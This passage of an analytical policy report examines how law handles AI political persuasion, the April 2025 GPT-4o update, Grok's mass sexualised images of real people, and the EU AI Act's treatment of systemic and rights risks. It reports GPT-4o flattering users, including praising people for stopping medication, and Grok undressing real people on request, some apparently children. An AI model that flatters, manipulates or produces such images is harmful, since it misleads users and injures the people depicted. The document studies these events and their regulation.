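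Public nuisance law, which lets a government sue over harm to the public's health or safety, may offer another route through the courts. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege public nuisance as well as consumer protection violations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so several state courts will consider similar arguments. A win could help states sue over harms spread thinly across the population. But these complaints still rely heavily on suicides, violence and injured children, so they won't show whether a court would accept the theory without such harms.

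## Which law covers manipulation by a frontier model?

Companion chatbot laws address manipulation in a few settings. Connecticut's, for example, bans techniques that prolong a minor's use. These laws don't cover a general-purpose model that shifts adults' political opinions. That harm has no obvious victim, because a voter whose views moved a few points after a conversation usually has no complaint and may even be grateful for the information.

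### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, so it includes a doctor's advice as well as a campaign advert. Deception gives someone a false belief. Manipulation is harder to define, but people mostly use the word for influence that bypasses a person's judgment, which a manipulator can do without saying anything false.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a proposed tax. If the chatbot gives him good arguments for the tax, it is persuading him. If it invents a statistic, it is deceiving him. If it has learned that he feels abandoned by his friends and hints that supporters of the tax would accept him, it is manipulating him.

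The boundary between persuasion, deception and manipulation matters because the law treats them very differently. Political persuasion is legal almost everywhere and has strong protection in the United States. Deception is often illegal when used to sell something. Few laws prohibit manipulation itself, and a legislature that wanted to do so would have to distinguish it from ordinary advocacy and salesmanship.

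### How persuasive are the models?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in the journal Science, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The models had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

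Models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points, or 27 percent more, when told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

Training made a larger difference, increasing persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. In the most successful method, a second model learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the user added less than half a point, so these results lend less support to the common fear of individually targeted propaganda.

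The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When they told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, whether or not they were true.

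This finding complicates any attempt to outlaw manipulation. Much of the measured effect is probably ordinary persuasion, because most of the claims were accurate and an honest advocate would also argue with facts. One could reply that nobody can properly judge dozens of claims in a few minutes, so presenting that many bypasses a person's judgment even if most of them are accurate. The later experiments give that reply some support.

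Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with several groups of people, including experts, in text-based arguments about British policy. The experts could win cash prizes and had time to prepare. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
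|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt lied to.

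However, the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Do these effects carry over to real elections?

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, came closer to real politics by having models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts.

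A direct comparison, however, found no evidence that a chatbot changed more minds than a campaign advert. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) randomly assigned 5,267 people to a chatbot, an advert of 30 to 60 seconds, or a placebo, on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The result deserves a lot of weight because the chatbot and advert groups were alike, whereas a comparison with adverts in older studies mixes different people and years. It doesn't show that chatbots have no effect, and the model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now old.

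Behaviour is harder to study than opinion. Ballots are secret, so researchers can't check how anyone voted. The best behavioural evidence comes from charitable donations. In a 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, a model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The stake was also only a pound, and people may be more careful with a vote.

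### What would it take to change 100,000 votes?

A rough calculation shows why small effects might still matter. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users who can vote in an election. A tenth of them discuss the election with it, and 2 percent of those change their vote:

50,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 100,000 votes

The number of users is the safest assumption, since hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, although not all in one country. The figure of a tenth is a guess, and it should count only real conversations about which candidate to choose, not questions about when the polls close.

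The 2 percent figure needs the most care because none of the experiments above measured actual votes. Someone who moves from 30 to 34 on a scale where 50 is neutral still prefers the same candidate, so a four-point rise in support doesn't mean that 4 percent of people switch sides. If every user moved four points, 2 percent would switch only if one user in fifty had started within four points of neutral, favoring the candidate the chatbot argued against. That is plausible, but in a very divided electorate the share could be smaller.

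The number of votes changed also depends on when the conversations happen. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after one month. If the effect on votes fades at the same rate, conversations a month before the election would change about 40,000 votes instead of 100,000. With the decay measured after up to ten months, the figure would be about 14,000.

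The calculation also assumes that every conversation pushes voters the same way. If 55,000 voters switched to one candidate and 45,000 to the other, the net change would be only 10,000. In the experiments, a researcher told each model which side to take. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, so its effects may largely cancel out. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions. Only someone who controls the model's training or hidden instructions, usually the developer, could easily push millions of conversations in one direction.

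Changing even 100,000 votes might not change an election's result. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 11,800 votes. If 100,000 Americans had switched from Biden to Donald Trump, spread across the country in proportion to turnout, about 3,200 of them would have been in Georgia. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so Biden would still have won the state by more than 5,000. The same number of switches in a few close states could have changed the national result.

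There are good reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory. Researchers paid people to take part, and the conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would choose to argue with a chatbot for that long, and a rival campaign would be trying to win them back. But Nature Asia (2025) points out that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which could have made them more resistant than ordinary users and led the study to underestimate the effect. People also talk to chatbots repeatedly, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations add up.

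### The GPT-4o update

One training change can alter conversations for a very large number of people. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything. Some posted conversations in which it congratulated them on stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

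OpenAI said it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. People tend to reward agreement, so this weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of the company's standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company released the model.

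OpenAI apparently didn't set out to change anyone's beliefs, and the episode isn't evidence about politics. But flattery is closer to manipulation than a list of facts is, because it appeals to people's wish for approval. The flattery was also a property of the model, and businesses that built products on GPT-4o could not have chosen its training signals.

Updates had changed GPT-4o's influence on people before. In the 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were about the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI had trained them after their initial training. Users had no practical way to see this difference.

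### Catastrophe laws

The state catastrophe laws don't cover persuasion, so an update that made a model flatter people, like the one in April 2025, wouldn't be a reportable safety incident under SB 53 for that alone.

Adding manipulation to the model behaviours these laws list would still leave out models trained below the threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that training GPT-4o took about 4 × 10^25. If that is right, GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in their 2025 experiments, wasn't legally a frontier model. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of the threshold, and a campaign could train it further to persuade and run it without the developer's help. Newer flagship models probably exceed the threshold, so a wider law would cover the most popular chatbots but not a small model built for propaganda.

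### Consumer deception law

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is "material", meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product or service. A chatbot's false claim about a candidate's voting record may mislead people, but it doesn't affect what they buy.

A false claim about the chatbot itself is different. Suppose a developer advertises its model as politically neutral after secretly training it to favour one party. Neutrality may well be a reason to choose the product, so the advertising could be deceptive even if every political fact in the model's answers were true. This is probably the strongest case under American law against deliberate political manipulation by a developer, but a developer can avoid it by not claiming that its model is neutral.

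The FTC's power over unfair practices is less useful here because a changed vote would not qualify as substantial injury as easily as lost money or damaged health.

Disclosure rules might help if they required the right message. Many chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but Hackenburg and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. A warning about persuasion seems to work better. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), with about 3,200 Americans in total, a warning before the conversation cut the model's persuasive effect by roughly 46 percent. It is unclear whether people would keep paying attention to a warning they saw every day.

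### Election law

American election law mostly regulates campaign money and advertising, and the voting process. It limits contributions, requires campaigns to say who paid for an advert, and forbids people from posing as representatives of an opposing candidate. Many states also restrict fake images or recordings of candidates close to an election. None of these rules covers a chatbot that answers a voter's question with a one-sided but genuine argument.

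If a developer biased its model in a candidate's favor at the candidate's request, prosecutors might treat the help as an illegal corporate contribution. A company that doesn't coordinate with a candidate has much more freedom, because corporations may spend their own money on political speech. Campaign finance law would also be hard to apply to unintended bias, which involves no campaign and no decision to help anyone.

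The First Amendment limits how far any law could restrict manipulation. Political speech has the strongest protection, and the Supreme Court has held that many lies are protected. A ban on "manipulative" political arguments would also require officials to judge which arguments are acceptable. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one on free-speech grounds. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech.

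### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has the law that comes closest to a general ban. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To break the ban on manipulation, an AI system must meet every part of a long test:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
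- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- people therefore take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken;
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm.

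A developer might secretly train its chatbot to favour one party. The secrecy could make the technique deceptive, and some users would vote differently as a result. But it isn't clear who suffers significant harm. The act's preamble mentions effects on health and financial interests in particular, and a changed vote is neither kind of effect. A regulator could argue that an unfair election harms voters as a group, since the article covers harm to groups and the preamble's examples aren't a complete list. A court might accept this argument, but it would stretch the article beyond the harms the drafters named.

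The GPT-4o update raises the opposite difficulty. If a user had stopped taking medication because ChatGPT praised the idea, the injury could easily be significant. But OpenAI could argue that it hadn't used a "purposefully manipulative" technique, because the flattery was an accident of training. That defence might fail, because under the preamble a company needn't intend harm for the ban to apply, and the article covers effects as well as aims. The ban therefore looks most useful against a system that injures someone's health or finances, and least certain to cover one that changes an election.

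The ban also doesn't cover most ordinary persuasion. The models in the experiments mainly presented claims, most of them accurate, and a system that does this openly is unlikely to meet the first part of the test. This seems right, because a ban wide enough to cover every effective argument would also cover public health campaigns.

### OpenAI and Google disagree

Since no statute clearly requires American developers to test how well their models persuade, much depends on the companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's original framework included persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed persuasion ten days before the flattering GPT-4o update. The removal shows how little the framework dealt with everyday influence on users, though it can't have caused the update's problems,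 since the category didn't test for flattery.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the framework because persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That threshold is far higher than SB 53's. OpenAI also said that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and that it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

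The framework also says that a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The experiments show that persuasion is measurable. It might also be hard to remedy, because a country can't easily rerun an election. Severity is the main obstacle, and persuasion fails that test mainly because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

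Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, and the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google included this threshold because someone could misuse such a model to cause large-scale harm. If a model reaches it, Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

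Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It also says that harm from manipulation develops more slowly and that society can defend itself, so it doesn't recommend security measures that would seriously slow innovation. OpenAI could agree with all of that. The companies mainly disagree about whether a slow and uncertain harm belongs in the same document as biological weapons.

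One practical advantage of Google's approach is that somebody has to keep measuring manipulation. A Google DeepMind study (2026) measures how often a model attempts manipulation separately from how well the manipulation works. The frequency of attempts matters for accidents such as the GPT-4o update, where nobody asked the model to manipulate anyone. Persuasion experiments that instruct a model to change people's minds can't detect a tendency to manipulate without being asked.

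SB 53 could make Google's commitment binding, if a court accepts that manipulation belongs in a framework for catastrophic risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and finds that vague wording makes it hard to determine whether companies have kept their commitments. If the act did apply, Google could be fined for breaking a commitment that OpenAI no longer makes, which would give companies a reason to commit to less. The EU's Code of Practice partly offsets this by listing harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess.

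## Which laws responded when Grok made sexual images at scale?

Existing law should handle fake sexual images of real people much more easily than political persuasion, which few laws address. Many countries had already banned sharing such images, and the victims can see what someone has done to them. Around New Year 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images in enormous numbers.

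### How many images were there?

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owned. Users could ask it there to alter a photo of a real person, and it posted the result publicly. xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Requests rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

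The three journalists used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about 3 million. Its figure is higher partly because it includes men and children.

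The nonprofit's sample contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and a person's age is often hard to judge from a picture.

These figures don't measure how many images were illegal. Neither method tested whether the person in a picture was real or had consented, and the nonprofit's count included images of people in underwear or swimwear. Australia's online safety regulator said the child-related examples it had reviewed by mid-January didn't meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *Global regulators crack down on explicit content on Elon Musk's Grok*.

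X restricted Grok's image tools to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to draw women in bikinis but still drew them in leotards. The limits also didn't apply to Grok's own app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform.

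### Why SB 53 didn't apply

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, in the middle of the surge. The abuse met some elements of the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", since it was foreseeable and xAI contributed materially to it. But a court could have found the casualty threshold met only by treating the distress of more than 50 victims as "serious injury". It would also be hard to count losing control of one's own likeness as property damage, or millions of separate requests over nine days as a single incident.

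Even a court that read the act generously would then have had to apply its list of behaviours, which doesn't include making sexual images. Grok hadn't helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or committed one of the named crimes without human oversight. It hadn't escaped anyone's control either, because it was doing what users asked. If its image generator was a separate model below the act's computing threshold, the act didn't apply to that model.

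The basic transparency report is the only part of SB 53 that might have helped, if xAI had used it to publish a ban on images that undress real people and then failed to enforce the ban. The report still wouldn't have shown how often Grok produced such images despite the ban, and the act didn't require xAI to report them as a safety incident.

### State and federal law in the United States

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and two days later sent the company a letter demanding that it stop making and distributing the images. California already had a suitable law, which let people sue over fake sexually explicit images of themselves. AB 621, an amendment that took effect on the same day as SB 53, extended liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids this conduct and let public prosecutors sue too.

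This is the division of labour Wiener describes, since a separate statute can apply to a developer. But the statute covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake bikini picture may fall outside it. Bonta's office doesn't seem to have announced a penalty or settlement since.

The main federal law, the Take It Down Act, was signed on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It is unclear who "publishes" an image when a user requests it and Grok's account posts it. The act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but it gave them until 19 May 2026, more than four months after the surge, to set up a process for doing so.

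The Take It Down Act still doesn't require a developer to stop its model from making these images. Its removal duty covers services that mainly host what users post, so it applies to X but probably not to Grok's own app. The act's definition of an intimate image also excludes most pictures of people in swimwear.

Victims have also sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over sexual images Grok had made of her. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), plaintiffs in other complaints allege that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails" and trained its model on child sexual abuse material. The training allegation is unproven, but it concerns a decision only the developer could have made.

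xAI blames the users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. A bill that the US Senate passed unanimously in January, the DEFIANCE Act, also puts responsibility on users. It would let victims sue the people who created the images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*, but it still needed the approval of the House.

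Virginia and Oregon took the opposite view when they sued Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. According to AsiaOne, one of Virginia's two main arguments is that the companies designed Grok without safeguards that most competitors had. Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" didn't necessarily mean a person was underage. The other argument is that X misled the public in January about its changes, because people could still make the images in the app and on the website.

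The second argument is legally stronger because consumer law has always covered false claims about a product. The first would do more to address critics' concerns if it succeeded, because it would hold a developer responsible for how it built its model. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, which could total a very large sum. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such material has no place in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

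### Platform law in Britain and the European Union

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, acted quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*). Under the Online Safety Act, sharing intimate images without consent is a "priority offence", which means X must take proactive steps to keep such images off its platform. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its revenue and ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

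Nine months later, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but hadn't yet decided whether X had broken the law. It was examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how users could report it, and how X responded to reports. These questions concern the platform and don't directly cover how xAI trained Grok or why the model followed requests to undress people. However, by October the company had also stopped British users from generating pornographic content in the standalone Grok service, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

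The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation. It hadn't reached a decision by early December.

Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA without assessing Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The DSA therefore already required X to assess the kind of harm that Grok caused.

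### The EU bans systems that make these images

The Grok episode also started a European version of the argument over SB 53. When members of the European Parliament called for a ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen replied that the DSA and other existing laws were sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act hadn't included a ban, but the Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

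The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out when a company may not put such a system on the market:

- the system's purpose is to make this material; or
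- the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

Grok would fall under the second condition. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse. A developer may still build a model capable of making such images, as long as the system it sells has adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is the same as for the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

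A developer that only supplies a model for another company's app might argue that the app company is responsible for the finished system. The ban also excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts, so much of what Grok posted in January, including ordinary bikini pictures, would still be outside it.

The ban won't end the problem even for nude images. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 46 women and four men were depicted in fake sexual images or associated with them. Most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. The researchers want the ban to cover people who misuse freely downloadable models, and they want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to take more responsibility.

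### Speed, reach, change and redress

| Law | First step in 2026 | Does it reach the developer? | Has it changed Grok? | What have victims got? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California law on intimate images | 14 January | Yes | Perhaps contributed to the January limits | No known payment |
| Take It Down Act | Removal duty from 19 May | Only as owner of a platform | No duty to change it | Removal on request |
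| Virginia and Oregon consumer law | 23 November | Yes | Not so far | Nothing yet |
| UK Online Safety Act | 5 January | Mainly as owner of a platform | Probably, at least in Britain | No known payment |
| EU Digital Services Act | 8 January | Mainly as owner of a platform | Perhaps contributed to the January limits | No known payment |
| EU ban under the AI Act | 2 December | Yes | Too early to tell | A right to complain or go to court |

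The laws did best on speed, at least in opening investigations. Regulators were asking questions within a week, and X imposed its main restrictions within two weeks, but eleven months later none of the main investigations had produced a fine.

It's hard to know how far the law caused X's changes in January, because bad publicity peaked at the same time and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether, which a government can do without first proving a violation. The best sign that law mattered is xAI's statement that it was blocking images of people in skimpy clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the Sunday Times' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). The October limits on sexual content in Britain fit the same pattern. These limits changed what users in some places could get from Grok, but they don't show that xAI retrained the underlying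 model.

The laws did worst at giving victims redress. A victim can ask X to take a picture down, but by then thousands of people may have seen it. Fines and civil penalties normally go to the government. Private suits could bring compensation, but they are slow. The Swedish lawyer Anders Bergsten told the Sunday Times that taking a platform to court is "a really difficult and heavy process".

### What each side can claim

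Defenders of narrow catastrophe laws can fairly argue that other laws were able to address Grok's images. California already had a law that applied, older consumer statutes could be used against xAI, and the EU wrote a new ban within months without treating the images as a catastrophe.

But this success doesn't extend easily to other harms. xAI's developer and platform businesses belonged to one group, so platform laws put pressure on the company that had built the model. By contrast, OpenAI doesn't own the hiring software that runs on its models. The images were also visible to their victims, and sharing them was already illegal in many countries, though the law on merely creating them was less settled. None of this is true of a small bias in hiring or a gradual shift in political opinion. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect from regulators on more contested harms if they can't act effectively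 on images of child abuse.

That gives critics a good argument, although part of the delay may be political. The US government is pressing European regulators hard to enforce the DSA less, and a wider catastrophe law wouldn't remove that pressure.

Adding sexual images to SB 53 might have achieved little. xAI would have had to assess the risk and publish a summary, but X already had a similar duty in Europe and left Grok out of its reports. SB 53's penalties are also far smaller than the EU's. The EU's ban is a better model for critics because it requires companies to have safeguards that work, whatever they wrote in their risk assessments.

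## What happens when frontier rules include rights, as in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Act covers both catastrophes and harms to rights. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", which includes risks to society and to fundamental rights such as equal treatment and privacy. The Act's text is close to the broad frontier law that American critics want. But the Code of Practice that spells out these duties always requires a full assessment for only four risks, which don't include discrimination.

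### The definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65) of the act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

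Unlike SB 53's definition, this one sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and the harm can build up over many incidents. A model that ranks Black applicants lower in thousands of hiring products could in principle qualify. The act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

The EU also covers more models. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also designate models below that threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the EU's. Both counts are probably too low, because they leave out models that Epoch hasn't estimated. GPT-4o is above only the EU's threshold,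 if Epoch's estimate is right.

Article 55 gives the developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Under *Article 55*, the second duty covers risks that stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. It therefore applies to decisions about training, which American civil rights law mostly doesn't. It also requires developers to reduce the risk, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to disclose how they manage it.

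### How rights became optional in the third draft

The article doesn't explain how to do any of this, so the AI Office chose independent experts to write a Code of Practice. Developers don't have to sign it, but those that don't sign must show in some other adequate way that they comply with the act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

From its first draft, the Code sorted risks into two groups. The third draft, of March 2025, changed the second group's label from "additional" to "optional", according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. This group included discrimination and privacy. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explains that developers had to consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess it fully only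 if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. They no longer had to define levels of risk for the optional group, but they did have to define an unacceptable level for each risk in the main group. Outside assessors only had to examine the risks the developer had selected, so they had no duty to point out one it had missed.

It's hard to say who asked for the change. The experts had received 336 submissions on the second draft, including from industry, academics and civil society. Tech Policy Press reports that a participant at a workshop for civil society groups spoke of a need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, and one remark is weak evidence of why the experts acted.

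Their stated reason, quoted by CDT, was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the GDPR, the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's own rules for AI systems. This is essentially Wiener's argument for SB 53, and they accepted it even though the law they were interpreting explicitly mentions fundamental rights.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act objected that they had never agreed to make these assessments voluntary. In their view, a model's capabilities or reach determine whether the heaviest duties apply, and a developer under those duties must assess every kind of risk named in the act, including risks that older models also pose. They also argued that a code can't narrow a law that legislators have passed.

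Civil society groups raised further objections in a joint letter. According to CDT (2025), they warned that the draft departed from the International AI Safety Report, and that it would be a poor basis for future technical standards because it mentioned rights only for information.

Article 3(65) says that the risk, and not just the model, must be tied to high-impact capabilities, which is a problem for the negotiators. But judging by the preamble's examples, the legislators thought discrimination could be a systemic risk, which weakens the case for excluding it altogether. The most natural reading is that discrimination counts in some cases, and the experts' final text is closer to that reading than the third draft was.

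### Would the other European laws do the job?

CDT's main reply to the experts was that the other laws don't reach the model's developer. American critics make the same point about civil rights law. The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, do deal with rights, but they apply to the company that provides the finished system. That company has to reduce only the risks it can reasonably address through the system's design or by giving users technical information. If hiring software is biased because of the underlying model, redesigning the software may not remove the bias.

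The high-risk rules also require a fundamental rights impact assessment, but only from public authorities and some private companies. The developer doesn't have to give the hiring company all the information it would need to find the problem. Under the third draft, developers had to document their methods for detecting bias in training data, but they didn't have to share that information with companies that build on the model.

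The platform laws are even less suitable. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks to rights applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover a company that only sells access to a model. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' market power, doesn't require any assessment of fundamental rights.

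Privacy law is the exception, because the GDPR applies directly to training on personal data. CDT replies that European regulators judge models case by case and leave developers much discretion over safeguards, so a common standard in the Code would have helped. That's reasonable, but the gap in privacy law is much smaller than the gap in discrimination law. The experts' reason was fairly good for privacy and weak for bias that begins in the model.

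### The path of a rights risk in the final Code

The final Code, published in July 2025, partly reversed the third draft's change. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to look for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, sexual images made without consent, and risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes.

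Signatories must always treat four "specified" risks as systemic:

1. helping someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident;
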